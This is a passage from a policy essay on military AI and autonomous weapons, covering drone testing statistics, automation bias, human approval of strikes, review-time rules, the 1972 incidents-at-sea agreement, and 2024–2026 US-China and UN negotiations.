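More testing would have had limited value in preventing the loss of the Tornado, because tests and exercises had already exposed the Patriot's misclassifications and weak IFF. The Army needed a rule requiring it to repair known faults or restrict the weapon before anyone relied on it. At Dhahran in 1991, by contrast, running the computer for 100 hours in a test could have revealed the timing error, and a prompt update would have corrected it.

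Testing also requires a large number of trials. If a drone makes no mistake in n independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it attacks the wrong target less than once in 10,000 flights, they need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. If the recognition software is then updated, those trials don't establish the new version's error rate, because they tested the old one.

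No force can fly 30,000 trials for each weekly update. Testers can simulate the trials, as the directive tells them to do whenever feasible, but a simulated street contains only what its programmers thought to include. Engineers can reduce the problem by separating the code that keeps a drone inside its permitted area from the code that recognises targets. The boundary code can be simple enough to test thoroughly and can stay the same while the rest changes.

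### Helping people to doubt the right outputs

The results from the West Point cadets and Skitka's students suggest that training may help against automation bias. But it did not reduce the students' errors of omission, so it is a poor remedy when a system fails to give a warning.

Displays can make some errors easier to see. An indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending would have contradicted the report that misled the captain of the Vincennes. The directive requires clear feedback on a system's status. The sailors on the Gettysburg lacked that feedback and did not know that their IFF was out of order. The requirement was already in force in 2024, but the ship's combat system is decades older than the directive.

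Displays that show uncertainty are hard to get right. If a classifier is correct about 99 per cent of tracks, its display might show "99 per cent" beside an alarm that is probably false, because attacks are rare. An accurate display has to account for how rare attacks are, and someone has to estimate that again when a crisis begins. A plain fact may help more than a percentage. For example, an analyst who sees "Last checked against an image in 2013" can look for a newer image.

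Armed forces could borrow a remedy for complacency from airports. Screening software inserts false images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener whether she caught them. Suppose an analyst checks 50 targets a day and one real target in 1,000 is wrong. She will meet an error about once in 20 working days, which is too seldom to keep her looking. If her supervisors plant one false target in every 50, she will meet one a day. They will also learn what share of errors she misses, in busy weeks as well as quiet ones. The planted targets must never reach a weapon, and they must resemble real mistakes, or analysts will learn to spot only the planted ones.

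### Does human approval help when the data are wrong?

The most popular proposal is to require a person's approval before each attack. Critics object that people approved most of the attacks that went wrong, and the incidents already described give them a good deal of support:

| Incident | What people relied on | Separate evidence of the error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Warning screens | Direct reports from radars and satellites | Officers checked in time |
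| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot's classification and a failed IFF query | Plans for returning aircraft | Crew fired |
| Flight 752, 2020 | One misaligned radar | Civilian radar picture | Operator fired |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Ship's radar picture | Carrier's record of aircraft still in the air | Captain fired |
| Minab, 2026 | Old target record | Recent satellite images | Commanders attacked |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Report written with AI | The original intelligence | Someone checked in time |

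People stopped the error in the two cases where they checked separate evidence in time. In the other four, a person decided to attack, but this added little protection because the decision rested on the same faulty picture. Requiring human approval would therefore have changed none of these four cases, while requiring the person to check a second source might have changed all of them if one was available in time.

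The table is not a fair sample, however. Errors that people catch early, such as a hospital wrongly included on a target list, seldom become public, so the table makes human review look worse than it is.

Requiring approval also slows an attack down, which helps even if the reviewer cannot see the fault. If the thousand drones that share one flaw meet the same conditions and need no approval, they can all attack the wrong targets in the same minute. If ten officers share the approvals and spend two minutes on each, the force can make only five attacks a minute. If news of the first mistake takes 20 minutes to arrive, about 100 attacks will have gone ahead instead of 1,000. That would still be a disaster, but the other side might find it easier to believe that the cause was a malfunction if the attacks then stopped.

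The critics are therefore right that an officer's approval is a weak test of whether a target is correct. Approval does more to limit how many mistakes follow the first. A government that wants it to do both has to specify what the officer must examine, as well as require a signature.

### Rules that make time

Some rules reduce haste by reserving decisions for people. The Senate committee's draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to choose nuclear targets, though a separate bill from Senator Gillibrand would ban that too. Haste is most dangerous in a nuclear crisis, and a state with secure nuclear forces loses little by waiting for a person to decide, so the ban on AI in launch decisions is one of the easier limits to accept.

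A minimum review time would suit planned attacks. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If a rule required two analysts to spend half an hour each on every target, the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran would have needed 1,000 hours of work, or 125 analysts working eight hours each. The United States could provide that many, particularly as they can do much of the work before a war starts. The rule would limit the number of targets to what the available analysts could review.

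A rule that requires half an hour of review at a screen would be better if it also required a recent image of each building, because reviewers may not spend the whole time thinking. Such an image would probably have saved the school in Minab.

Minimum decision times don't help when a missile leaves the crew only seven seconds. In such cases, people have to make the important decisions earlier, and those decisions may have little to do with software. Iran's rule that the operator needed permission to fire did not prevent the shootdown of flight 752, but closing the airspace over Tehran would have kept the plane on the ground, whatever the radar showed. The two sides would have to agree to any automatic pauses like those in stock markets.

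### The incidents at sea agreement of 1972

Confidence-building measures act on secrecy and fear. Puscas describes them as flexible tools, such as exchanges of information and limits on military activity, for reducing ambiguity and mistrust between states or preventing escalation.

A favourite model is the agreement on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972. In the 1960s their warships and aircraft harassed one another so closely that they sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet destroyers on two successive days.

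Under the agreement, the two navies promised to stay well clear of each other's formations, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships. They would normally announce dangerous activities three to five days ahead. After a collision they would exchange information through their naval attachés, and their officers would meet every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or what they could carry.

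Sean Lynn-Jones, a political scientist, called the agreement a quiet success in a 1985 article, and serious incidents did become rarer. It is hard to say how much of this the agreement caused, since relations improved in the same years. But the agreement and its annual meetings continued through the tensions of the early 1980s. It had no inspectors, but a captain could see for himself whether a Soviet ship was aiming at him, and could do the same in return if the other side broke the rules.

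Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Rivals would agree on how their uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, so each side would know what to expect.

Their proposal would need more precise rules than those negotiated in 1972, which set no minimum distance and left captains to judge what "well clear" meant. A drone needs a specific distance. If northern programmers choose 500 metres and southern programmers choose two kilometres, a northern drone that is following its rules will look to the south as if it is breaking them. The two sides would have to agree on distances and on what a drone does when it is fired at or loses contact. Once they agree, though, a programmer can put the same rule into every drone at once, whereas an admiral has to persuade hundreds of captains.

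Such an agreement would have prevented few of the incidents described so far, because most of them happened within one force or during a war. It would be more useful after a case like India's stray missile in 2022. India took two days to admit the mistake, even though the Indian and Pakistani armies had had a hotline for decades. A duty to report a malfunction within an hour would have helped more than another hotline.

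### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covered the most important decision but not warning systems or the software that advises leaders, and it included no way to check compliance.

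After a summit in Washington in September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details.

An agreement to set up a channel only commits the parties to further work. The two statements, as reported, do not define what counts as an AI-related incident, how quickly a government must report one or whether soldiers or diplomats will answer. A drone that fires by mistake would presumably qualify, but a false intelligence report like the one about the Chinese ship might not. A government can also refuse to use the channel. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's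 defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader agreement between Trump and Xi, which he said would involve humans in military decisions generally, not only those about nuclear weapons (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But "involve" is a weaker word than "control". An officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name on a list is involved, and so is an engineer who chose the target types a month earlier. Until the governments say which decisions they mean and what the person has to do, each can believe that its present practice already complies.

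The wording is also a problem among allies, whose standards differ. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight", and 42 states at the United Nations talks asked for "meaningful human control", according to an essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website.

### The United Nations talks

Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 the parties told a group of experts to draft parts of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign group, counted more than 70 states that had by then said they were ready to negotiate on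 the basis of its text.

The review conference that ended on 21 November agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that an overwhelming majority wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and that seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish one within a year. The Guardian emphasised Russia's objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attribute the result to American opposition as well.

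The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) more hopefully presents the same decision as opening a path to an agreement. The decision goes beyond the experts' mandate because states now have to work on an instrument, not just on possible parts of one. But any party can still stop it, and no state has to change a weapon in the meantime.

States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, an example of the security dilemma weakening an existing agreement.

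Even a strong treaty might leave out decision-support systems. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A treaty with that description would not cover the strike on Minab, because people ordered it.

### Are limits worth having if nobody can verify them?

Inspectors can rarely prove what a drone's software will do, so sceptics think that honest states would keep to most limits on autonomy and others would break them. Their strongest precedent is the ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret programme, which the treaty had no inspectors to find.

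The agreement on incidents at sea, from the same year, suggests a different answer for rules about behaviour. The southern state in the river example cannot check whether a person approves each northern attack, but it can see whether northern drones stay on their side of the river, keep at least a kilometre from its posts and show the agreed lights. If they do, it has some evidence that the north controls them. If they don't, it can respond in kind. Negotiators who want results soon should therefore start with behaviour that radars and cameras can observe.

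Promises about software are weaker but sometimes useful. In the testing game, the north should test its drone fully only if it thinks the south is more than 50 per cent likely to test too. Suppose it puts the chance at 45 per cent, and the south then promises to test. The south will certainly make this promise if it means to test, and will make it perhaps eight times in ten if it means to rush. The promise therefore raises the north's estimate to about 51 per cent, just enough to change its decision. If the north started at 30 per cent, the same promise would raise its estimate only to about 35 per cent and change nothing. The promise also wouldn't help in the version of the game where a head start is so valuable that rushing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

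The harm a state would suffer if its rival cheated matters as much as the chance of cheating. A country with missile submarines at sea can keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons even if it suspects that its rival does not, because automation would not let the rival win. But a country that relied on a rival's promise and removed the automatic mode from its ships' guns could lose those ships if the rival cheated.

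Some limits also benefit the force that adopts them, whatever its rival does. A force that confines its drones to a small area and retests them after updates will kill fewer of its own soldiers and start fewer fights by mistake. Verifying these limits would reassure its neighbours, but the force has reason to adopt them even without verification.
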